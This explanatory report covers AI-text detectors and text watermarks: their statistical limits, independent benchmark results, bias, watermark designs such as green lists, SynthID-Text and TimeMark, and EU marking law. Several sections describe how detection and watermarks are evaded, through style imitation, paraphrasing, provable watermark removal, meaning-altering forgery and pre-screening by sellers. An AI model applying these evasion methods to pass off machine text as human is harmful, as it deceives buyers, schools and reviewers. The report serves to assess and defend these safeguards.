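Outsiders know less about GPTZero, another commercial detector. The peer-review paper describes it as a neural classifier, while the research group Epoch AI writes that it relies on how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies. The product is closed, so customers can't check either description.

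### The total variation limit

However good the design, a detector can't separate texts that people and models are equally likely to write. The overlap between the two kinds of writing therefore limits every detector. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how little they overlap. If P_H(x) is the probability that a person writes text x, and P_A(x) the probability that a model does, then

TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

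where the sum covers all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

In a simplified example, every essay is plain, polished or eccentric. Human essays are 40% plain, 30% polished and 30% eccentric, and AI essays are 40% plain, 50% polished and 10% eccentric. The differences are 0, 20 and 20 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. The best simple rule is to flag polished essays, which catches 50% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones. No rule can make the gap between these two rates larger than TV.

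The usual summary of a detector's performance over all thresholds is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The limit on AUROC comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023):

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

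The formula holds because, at any threshold, the share of AI texts caught is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 100%. The area under this limit, plotted against the false positive rate, is the right-hand side of the formula. For TV = 0.2, that area is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best possible ranking of the three types of essay reaches 0.64, so even the best detector may fall short of this maximum. At the same TV, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 21% of the AI texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

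The formula is sound, but it doesn't give the value of TV for real writing. The pessimistic argument also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. The 2023 paper supports this assumption with a toy language and estimates for the GPT-2 models, but acknowledges that nobody can measure the true distance between text distributions precisely.

Schnell adds that there is no single P_H or P_A. A novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language have different distributions, and a model's distribution changes with its version and its prompt. A detector for general use has to work for every plausible pair, and some pairs are much closer together than others. (An operator can also push the AI distribution away from human writing on purpose, with a watermark.)

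### More text gives more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small TV makes detection hard only for a single sample. If TV is 0.2 and the two sources are equally common, the best detector is right about 60% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of text, a majority vote over its verdicts on 25 independent texts from the same source would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 texts, about 98%.

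In their general formula, the number of samples needed for an AUROC of ε grows with

(1/δ²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for one sample. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of samples. Detection stays possible as long as δ is above zero. In one experiment with GPT-2 text, giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The basic result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. These assumptions are reasonable for hundreds of posts from a social media account that is either a bot or a person. Sentences in one essay are not independent, because each depends on those before it. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula to such cases, and more sentences are needed when the dependence is stronger. The assumption of a common source is a bigger problem for someone buying text. A hundred essays from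 one broker may have a hundred authors, thirty of whom used a chatbot, and combining the scores wouldn't identify those thirty.

### What an error guarantee covers

Zhou and colleagues take a more practical approach and control one of the two error rates. They gathered more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT, in eight fields such as medicine, news and law, and trained a detector that builds on Fast-DetectGPT. To test a new text, the detector compares its score with the scores of m human texts from the same field and calculates a p-value:

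p = (1 + number of human texts with a higher score) / (1 + m)

If 4 of 999 human texts score higher, p = 5 / 1,000 = 0.005, and a user who accepts a 1% false positive rate would flag the text. This p-value is the share of human texts that look at least this AI-like, not the probability that a person wrote this one.

At the 1% setting, the detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.7% of new human texts from the eight fields and caught between 82.7% and 98.7% of the AI texts. Zhou and colleagues then tried 2,000 human and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, a public benchmark. At the same setting, the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human texts, within the intended limit, but caught only 45.0% of the AI texts. At the 10% setting, it caught 90.6% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the human texts. The guarantee limits false accusations if the new human texts resemble the reference texts,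 but it doesn't limit how much AI text passes.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

The commercial detectors do better than this on plain AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching passage for each human one. The paper's lowest error rates depend on thresholds that Jabarian and Imas tuned on the same passages, so the table below uses their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

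Epoch AI tested newer models in mid-2026. Its 495 human passages came from 99 well-known writers and predated 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a prompt of a few words, and another 297 after receiving five passages by a particular author and instructions to imitate the style.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. The model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a new abstract from each article and separately refined the wording of each original abstract.

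| Test and kind of AI text | Human texts / AI texts | Human texts wrongly flagged: Pangram, GPTZero | AI texts missed: Pangram, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, matching passages | 1,992 / 1,992 per model | 0.0%, 0.7% | 1.3–2.7%, 0.3–2.9% |
| Epoch AI, short prompt | 495 / 297 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | 495 / 297 | 0%, 0% | 10.1%, 10.8% |
| Karr and colleagues, new abstract | 306 / 306 | 0%, 0% | 2.6%, 15.7% |
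| Karr and colleagues, refined abstract | 306 / 306 | 0%, 0% | 35.6%, 62.4% |

False positives were rare throughout. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%. The human texts were all published or professional prose, or everyday online writing from before chatbots. The share of AI text that detectors missed varied far more, depending on how the model came to write it.

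Style imitation matters most to a buyer, because a dishonest seller can do it with an ordinary prompt. It worked best in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25 of 99 passages, including 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. In fiction, Pangram missed 1 of 99.

Some commercial products are less cautious. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction, and missed only one of the plainly prompted AI passages. In the earlier test by Jabarian and Imas, it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages. A product's past results may therefore not predict how its next version will perform. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors got every human text wrong.

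### Short, edited and mixed texts

Very short texts contain less evidence, as the theory predicts. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on about 160 human passages of under 50 words and as many from each model. Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5% in any genre, and GPTZero's was at most 3.3%. In genres other than news, Pangram missed up to 6.7% of the AI passages and GPTZero up to 20%. For news by Claude Opus 4, they missed 22% and 44%, but that group apparently had only nine passages. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short texts.

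Edited texts are harder to assess because people disagree about whether they count as human. Pangram flagged 64% of the human abstracts that Gemini had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Karr and colleagues call this a false positive risk, because the ideas and the original draft were human. But their prompt told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. If human origin means that a person composed the wording, the detectors were mostly right when they flagged these abstracts and mostly wrong when they didn't.

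Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for texts that are part human and part AI, but it is less reliable than a plain "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for the "AI" labels of Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when low-confidence verdicts counted too. Applicants submit several essays each, so the chance that at least one is falsely flagged is higher than the rate for a single essay.

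Agreement between two detectors doesn't settle such cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second, even with "mixed" counted as AI. Nobody knew which articles were AI-written, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong about the other 108 in the second group.

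Rewriting an AI text, by hand or with another program, generally lowers the chance that a detector catches it.

### New models can defeat old detectors

A benchmark result applies to the models that existed at the time of the test. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how quickly such results go out of date. They took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions, released from June 2023 to August 2026, reduce each abstract to key points and rewrite it from those points. They trained their own classifiers and set each to a false positive rate of 1%.

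A classifier trained on the version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. The total variation distance (TV) is at least as large as the gap between a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, so it must be close to 0.99 for such versions and abstracts. Overlap between human and AI writing was therefore not the main obstacle here.

The main obstacle was that a detector may not have been trained on text from the model it needs to detect. For 18 of 20 new versions, a classifier trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Classifiers trained on newer models also failed on older ones: those trained on the latest GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of the GPT-4 rewrites.

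Using a separate classifier for every version increases false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Independent errors would have given about 21%, so the classifiers' errors partly overlapped. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

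They also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version in Epoch AI's test. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. Of 400 rewrites per model, it missed 26 by GPT-5 (6.5%) and 319 by Muse-Glimmer (79.8%). In Epoch AI's test, it had missed none of the plainly prompted passages. Those passages were longer, came from other models and were not based on human drafts, so the two results are compatible, but a buyer who had seen only Epoch AI's result would be badly misled. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, and its successor needs to be tested separately.

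### Non-native writers and other languages

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they mistake second-language writers' work for AI text. It comes from a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which the average false positive rate on non-native writers' essays was 61.3%. Schnell explains that several early detectors relied on predictability, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictable prose. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors flagged them less often, and the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

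That result describes the detectors of early 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of current ones. Schnell cites a 2024 study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers. But Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 analysis in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's proficiency.

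The low false positive rates in the newer tests may not hold for people learning English. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known writers, and Karr and colleagues did not evaluate multilingual writers. A buyer of essays by English learners would need to run the detector on a few thousand old essays by such learners before relying on it.

There is clear evidence that freely available detectors fail in languages other than English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One popular classifier flagged 81.4% of the human passages and on average rated human text as more AI-like than machine text. Another flagged 25.5% of the human passages and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. After recalibration on Kazakh text, predictability detectors had false positive rates of 0.6% to 1.4%, but they missed much of the machine text. In Chinese, according to *C-HAT-Bench* (2026),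 a simple predictability detector set to a 1% false positive rate was right only 52% to 59% of the time, depending on how the model had been used.

### Experienced human readers

People can also detect AI text, if they know what to look for. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Some of the AI articles had been further altered to disguise their origin.

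Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing judged the first 60 articles. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote missed 1 of the 150 AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. On the same 300 articles, Pangram caught 98.0% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the human ones, while GPTZero caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

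The experienced readers looked for words that chatbots overuse, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed signs of human writing, such as repeated use of "says" where a model would vary the verb. They could give reasons for each decision, which a reader can't get from Pangram's score alone.

Individual readers were less dependable than the vote. One caught only 59.3% of the AI articles, while the other four caught between 88% and 97%. Informal writing misled the weakest reader, who caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro. False positive rates for the five ranged from 1.3% to 12%. The group was also small and selected, since Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. At $2 per reader for each article, a panel of five costs $10 per text, whereas Jabarian and Imas paid Pangram about two cents. A panel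 is affordable for a disputed essay or a random sample, but not for a whole corpus.

### A pass is weaker evidence than a flag

The error rates make a pass much weaker evidence of human origin than a flag is of AI origin. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged 93.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 0.02% of the human abstracts, so a flag was about 4,700 times as probable for a GPT-5 rewrite as for a human abstract. This likelihood ratio is still about 1,000 for Muse-Glimmer rewrites, of which Pangram flagged only 20%. Both ratios depend on a single false positive. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.11%, but the ratio for Muse-Glimmer would still be about 180.

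When an abstract passes the detector, the strength of the evidence for a human author is the share of human abstracts that pass divided by the share of AI abstracts that pass. Nearly all human abstracts pass, as do 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites, so the ratio is about 15 in favour of a human author. For Muse-Glimmer, 79.8% of the rewrites pass, so the ratio is about 1.25, which is almost no evidence. If half of 1,000 abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites and the buyer kept those that passed, the buyer would keep about 500 human abstracts and 399 AI ones.

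The asymmetry arises because developers set their thresholds to keep false accusations rare and accept more misses in return. Lowering the threshold would make a pass more informative, but it would also lead to more human writing being rejected. A buyer can tolerate that more easily than a school can, since wrongly rejecting an essay costs a few dollars and involves no accusation.

Even the ratio of 15 holds only if the seller didn't choose which essays to submit. If the seller runs Pangram first and sends only the essays that pass, every AI essay in the delivery will pass again. The ratio is then 1, so the buyer's own check adds no evidence. The buyer also rarely knows which model a dishonest seller used, so a cautious buyer would assume it was the model that the detector handles worst.

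### Where makers and critics disagree

Pangram's *AI Education* concedes that the first generation of detectors was flawed and says the new generation is more than 99.9% accurate. The independent tests support this claim for false positives, at least for English prose by fluent writers, but the results for imitated styles and for Muse-Glimmer don't support it as a general figure for catching AI text.

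Karr and colleagues, who are among the critics, found no false positives in the abstracts from before chatbots. The dispute is over newer ones. Pangram flagged 14.9% of 336 original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with 2.1% flagged in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues see a risk of unequal treatment between fields, but a detector's maker could answer that theologians use chatbots more. The older abstracts support that answer, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 in theology. However, Geng and Poibeau point out that people also pick up habits from the AI text they read, and no record exists of how the newer abstracts were written.

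Geng and Poibeau think the key disagreement may come from different assumptions about human editing and the purpose of the test, rather than from technical questions. A detector that flags a model's polishing is useful to someone buying human wording but unfair to a student whose school allows polishing. Karr and colleagues want drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation to be considered before anyone is penalized over a score. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened submissions to one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one wholly human paper in that track, but that rate does not protect an author who wrote a paper and then had a model improve the English.

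## How text watermarks work and how well they hold up

A change in a model's style can defeat an AI-text detector but not a watermark test, because the key holder knows which pattern to look for. The pattern is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting, which removes signed metadata.

Such a pattern is possible because a model often has several acceptable next tokens and picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarking program instead uses a secret key and the preceding words to make the choice. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words in a text match the results.

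### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the scheme on which much later work builds. It goes through the same steps before every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, as it would without a watermark.
2. The program hashes the previous token, along with a secret key if the operator wants to keep the pattern private. It uses the result to start a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value.
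3. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
4. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The hive was", and the model gives "quiet" and "busy" a probability of 40% each and "empty" 20%. Only "busy" is green, and the bonus is 2. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, so the probabilities become 83% for "busy", 11% for "quiet" and 6% for "empty".

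The bonus matters much less when the model is nearly certain of the next token. After "Barack", "Obama" may have a probability of 99%, and it keeps about 93% even if it is red and every alternative is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, but it would rule out "Obama" whenever that token is red.

### Counting the green tokens

To test a text, the key holder recreates the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model itself. If G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens and γ the green list's share of the vocabulary, then

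z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A writer who knows nothing about the lists should produce about γT green tokens by chance. The formula measures how many standard deviations the actual count is above that number. If a 200-token essay has 130 green tokens and γ is 0.5,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

The usual bell-curve approximation predicts that about 1 in 90,000 unwatermarked texts would score this high, which is slightly too low. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that the green count in unwatermarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the exact figure is about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found more false positives in practice than the approximation predicts.

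Even the exact figure assumes that the tokens are independent, and repetition violates this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

They set their threshold at z = 4, for a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a company that tested a million human essays would wrongly flag about 30, compared with 10,000 at a 1% rate. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a 2026 study for the European Commission, Giovanni Puccetti notes that high-traffic providers may want fewer than one false positive in a million. To meet that standard, a detector would flag a 200-token text only if it had at least 134 green tokens, only four more than in the example.

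Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the scheme on about 500 news-style texts from a small open model, each 200 tokens long. With a bonus of 2, the texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test caught 98.4% of them. The test was therefore about 33,000 times as likely to flag a watermarked text as a human one, and about 60 times as likely to pass a human text as a watermarked one. But text from a model without this watermark passes as often as human text, so a pass does not help rule out such a model.

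The mark was also weaker than expected from a simple calculation. If the green tokens always held half of the model's probability, a bonus of 2 would make 88% of the tokens green, but the observed share was 80%. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) reports that a similar approximation closely matched the green-token rates of several models, so the size of the gap may depend on the model and the text.

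### Keeping the model's probabilities intact

The bonus doubled the model's probability for "busy", and changes like this can lower the quality of the text. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme he had developed at OpenAI that leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw.

The program uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate for the next token a number r between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "quiet", "busy" and "empty" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and r is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Then r^(1/p) is 0.05, 0.57 and 0.59, so the program writes "empty". The values of r change with the context, and on average each token is chosen exactly in proportion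 to its probability. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so someone with the key can recognise the text by adding up a score based on those values.

Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as they would be with dice, but someone who knows pi can tell from a record of the game that the rolls came from it.

A prototype watermark at OpenAI gave a reasonable signal with a few hundred tokens, but OpenAI never released it. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls Google DeepMind's later scheme, SynthID-Text, extremely similar to OpenAI's. Gemini uses SynthID-Text and Claude uses a version of it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

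*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the previous four tokens give every candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a two-round tournament, the program first draws four candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. It might draw "quiet", "busy", "busy" and "empty". If "quiet" scores 0 in the first round and "busy" and "empty" score 1, "busy" beats "quiet", and the program settles the tie between the other "busy" and "empty" at random. If "empty" goes through and scores higher than "busy" in the second round, the program writes "empty".

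Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. They can test a text by averaging its tokens' scores over all the rounds. Watermarked text has a higher average than unwatermarked text, which averages about 0.5.

With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged on average, because every token is equally likely to receive a 1. But the same context always produces the same scores, so the model's answers to a repeated question become somewhat less varied. The program skips the watermark when the same four tokens have already appeared in a response, because repeating the bias could make the text loop. An operator can strengthen the watermark by putting more than two candidates in each match, but this changes the average probabilities.

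To find out whether users noticed a difference, Google sent some Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01% and the share that were thumbs-down by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a separate study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

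This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but neither study measured detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on smaller open models, mostly at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a watermarked text can be at most 100 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. Their detector can also return no verdict on uncertain texts, which lowers the error rate among the rest.

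### Why some texts carry little signal

A watermark can affect the choice of a token only when the model has more than one likely option. In the first round of a SynthID-Text tournament, two draws from the "hive" probabilities produce different tokens 64% of the time. The winner then has the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75. When the draws produce the same token, the average is 0.5, as in ordinary text. The overall average is therefore 0.66, well above the ordinary level. After "Barack", the two draws differ only about 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505.

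Factual text has many positions where only one word fits. In Anthropic's example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word can only be "Mathematica". Code is similar, because a different symbol may break the program, although comments and variable names leave some freedom. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) describes a scheme that counts only the tokens for which the model had several plausible options, so that the forced ones don't weaken the result.

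Most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed also left the model little choice of words. Typically the model had reproduced a memorised human text almost word for word. If human origin depends on who composed the wording, the detector was arguably right not to flag these texts.

Short texts are also hard to test, because they have fewer tokens to count. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 1.9 for 40, and about 4% of human texts of that length would score at least as high. If the signal is weaker and only 55% of the tokens are green, a text needs about 1,600 tokens to reach a z of 4. Puccetti writes that marking methods perform significantly worse on texts shorter than 30 to 50 words.

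A model that only proofreads a text chooses few of its words, and Anthropic acknowledges that these may be too few for the watermark to be detected. This suits a buyer who counts proofread text as human. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark, because Claude chose every word. Anthropic also notes that detecting the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

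In a mixed text, the human part dilutes the signal. Suppose the schoolteacher wrote 800 tokens of her beekeeping essay and a model added 200, of which 160 are green. The model's passage has a z of 8.5 on its own. The whole essay has about 560 green tokens out of 1,000 and a z of 3.8, just below the threshold. A key holder could test each passage separately, but running several tests would require a higher threshold to keep the false positive rate down.

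The signal may also weaken as models improve, because larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. A developer's settings can matter too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

### Marks that survive editing and marks that resist forgery

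Light editing leaves most of a watermark in place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. Someone who knew the lists could turn up to 400 tokens red by changing 200, because each change can also turn the next token red. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give a z of 6.3, far above the threshold. Heavy rewriting can remove the watermark. Aaronson concedes that his scheme would not recognise a text after another AI had paraphrased it, and machine translation can have the same effect. Anthropic replies that a text in which every word is new may no longer count as AI-generated. That is reasonable only if a person, not another model, chose the new words.

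This durability also lets someone change a text's meaning without removing the watermark. Suppose a model's 200-token guide to beekeeping has 160 green tokens and advises readers never to open a hive in heavy rain. If someone changes "never" to "always", at most two tokens turn red, and z falls from 8.5 to about 8.2. The test still correctly shows that the model chose most of the words, but a reader may blame the provider for advice that the model didn't give.

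Puccetti considers this a basic trade-off. Marks that survive editing make it easier to alter a text and still have it attributed to the provider, while marks that resist such forgery are easy to remove. He compares watermarks with four alternatives. Structural marking builds a signal into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Signed metadata attaches a record to a file. With logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its model writes and checks a text against those copies. AI-text detection needs no cooperation from the provider.

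| Method | Detection | Editing needed to weaken it | Can outsiders learn the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Very high | A moderate share of the words | Partly, with considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | High | A moderate share of the words | Yes, from a large dataset |
| Signed metadata | Near-perfect | Any change | No, without secret information |
| Logging | Very high | A large share of the words, but under half | Partly, with considerable expertise |
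| AI-text detection | High | A moderate share of the words | Yes, from a large dataset |

These ratings are Puccetti's own judgements, based on the literature, and some need qualifying. The near-perfect rating for metadata applies only while the metadata is attached. The detectors he lists are research systems, and the best commercial ones have since done very well on plain AI text. Logging is less attractive than it looks in the table because, as Aaronson points out, a provider might reveal how other people use its model when it confirms a match. Logging also can't show that a model produced text that anyone might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

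Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law. He recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata for general-purpose models, though someone could still remove the metadata and then alter the watermarked text. Users of models with public weights can delete the watermarking step from the software, so he suggests structural marking for those models. One form of it is to train a model on watermarked text so that its output carries traces of the watermark. In work he cites, marking 5% of the training data was enough for statistically significant detection.

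He also proposes a central service that would check a text for signed metadata and then send the text to each provider's detector, so a buyer wouldn't have to guess which model a seller had used. But the false positives would add up. If ten providers' detectors each had a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, about 3 in 10,000 human texts would fail at least one test.

All these false positive rates apply only to people who write without knowing the pattern, so they don't cover deliberate forgery. Puccetti cites research in which outsiders learned enough about a watermark from a model's output to imitate it. A court should therefore not treat a z of 8 as proof against someone whose enemy had a motive to forge the text. For a buyer of human text, forgery is a smaller risk than removal of the watermark, which lets machine text through.

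### When any watermark can be removed

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that no watermark is strong against an attacker who can both judge whether one answer to a prompt is as good as another and make small changes that often preserve quality and together can lead to a wide range of other good answers. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

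A test with a low false positive rate rarely flags unmarked text, so the marked essays can be only a small part of all the good beekeeping essays that could exist. An attacker who can move freely among the good essays will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one.

Under the theorem, the new essay has to be as good an answer as the old one, but it may make different points. That would satisfy a dishonest broker who is paid per essay, but it might not satisfy someone who needs to keep a particular argument. Puccetti describes the result as preserving the text's meaning, which overstates it.

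Zhang and colleagues also removed the watermarks of three published schemes with only a minor loss of quality. But Puccetti cites a 2025 evaluation in which Harel-Canada and colleagues found that watermarks could resist this attack in practice. The two findings are compatible because the theorem requires both conditions, which a real attacker may not be able to meet. Zhang and colleagues expect the conditions to become easier to meet as models improve, so the 2025 result may not hold for later models.

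They still see uses for weaker watermarks, including keeping AI text out of training data. Many people who submit AI text will paste it in unchanged, and a weak watermark can catch them. It offers little protection against a seller who profits from getting past the test.

### Recovering the time of generation

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a date, by favouring green tokens at some positions and red ones at others. The provider controls that message, so it could backdate a text. *TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026) proposes a scheme that would let a court determine, without trusting the provider, when a model generated a text.

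TimeMark puts the time into the key. It divides time into short windows, for example of one minute, and makes each new key a hash of the previous one:

K_t = H(K_(t−1))

A hash is practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out yesterday's key from today's. A tamper-resistant device supervised by a regulator stores all the keys. In a dispute, examiners try the keys for the period in question until one matches the text.

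Each text also carries a fresh random code, so that outsiders can't learn a stable pattern and imitate it. In the experiment the code had 10 bits, which an error-correcting method expanded to 63. The decoder could recover the code even if it misread 13 of the 63 bits. Each bit took up ten tokens, and another 315 tokens were used to check the key and the code, so a text had to be at least 945 tokens long.

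Che and colleagues generated 800 watermarked and 800 unwatermarked texts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They recovered the correct time from every watermarked text and found no time in any of the others. Their reported accuracy of 100% is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.4%, given 800 successes. In the final check, an average of 77% of the tokens matched the pattern, but the main theoretical calculation assumed 92%, so the tiny failure probabilities it gives are too optimistic. Every watermarked text still passed the 65% threshold.

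The experiment was also easier than a real dispute, because it tried only five keys per text, the correct one and its neighbours. Che and colleagues estimate that a wrong key passes the final check about 5 times in 100 million. A year has 525,600 one-minute windows, so if examiners tried every key from a year on an unwatermarked text, they could have up to a 2.5% chance of finding a false date.

TimeMark also depends on the provider to build the system into its ordinary service, submit to audits and keep no copies of old keys. If the provider secretly kept last year's key, it could produce a text dated last year. The chain of hashes doesn't prevent postdating either, because anyone who obtains the current key can calculate all the later ones.

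Finally, the text must remain unedited. In the basic green-list scheme, each list depends only on the previous token, so changing a word affects at most two positions. In TimeMark, each list depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word near the beginning can make the date unrecoverable.

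## Marking laws and the watermarks now in use

TimeMark is experimental, but simpler watermarks are already in text that people generate every day. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, and both give European law as the reason.

### The legal duty and the voluntary Code

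Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video so that others can detect the content as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The qualification about feasibility matters a lot for text, where much less is feasible than for images. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. A provider that doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

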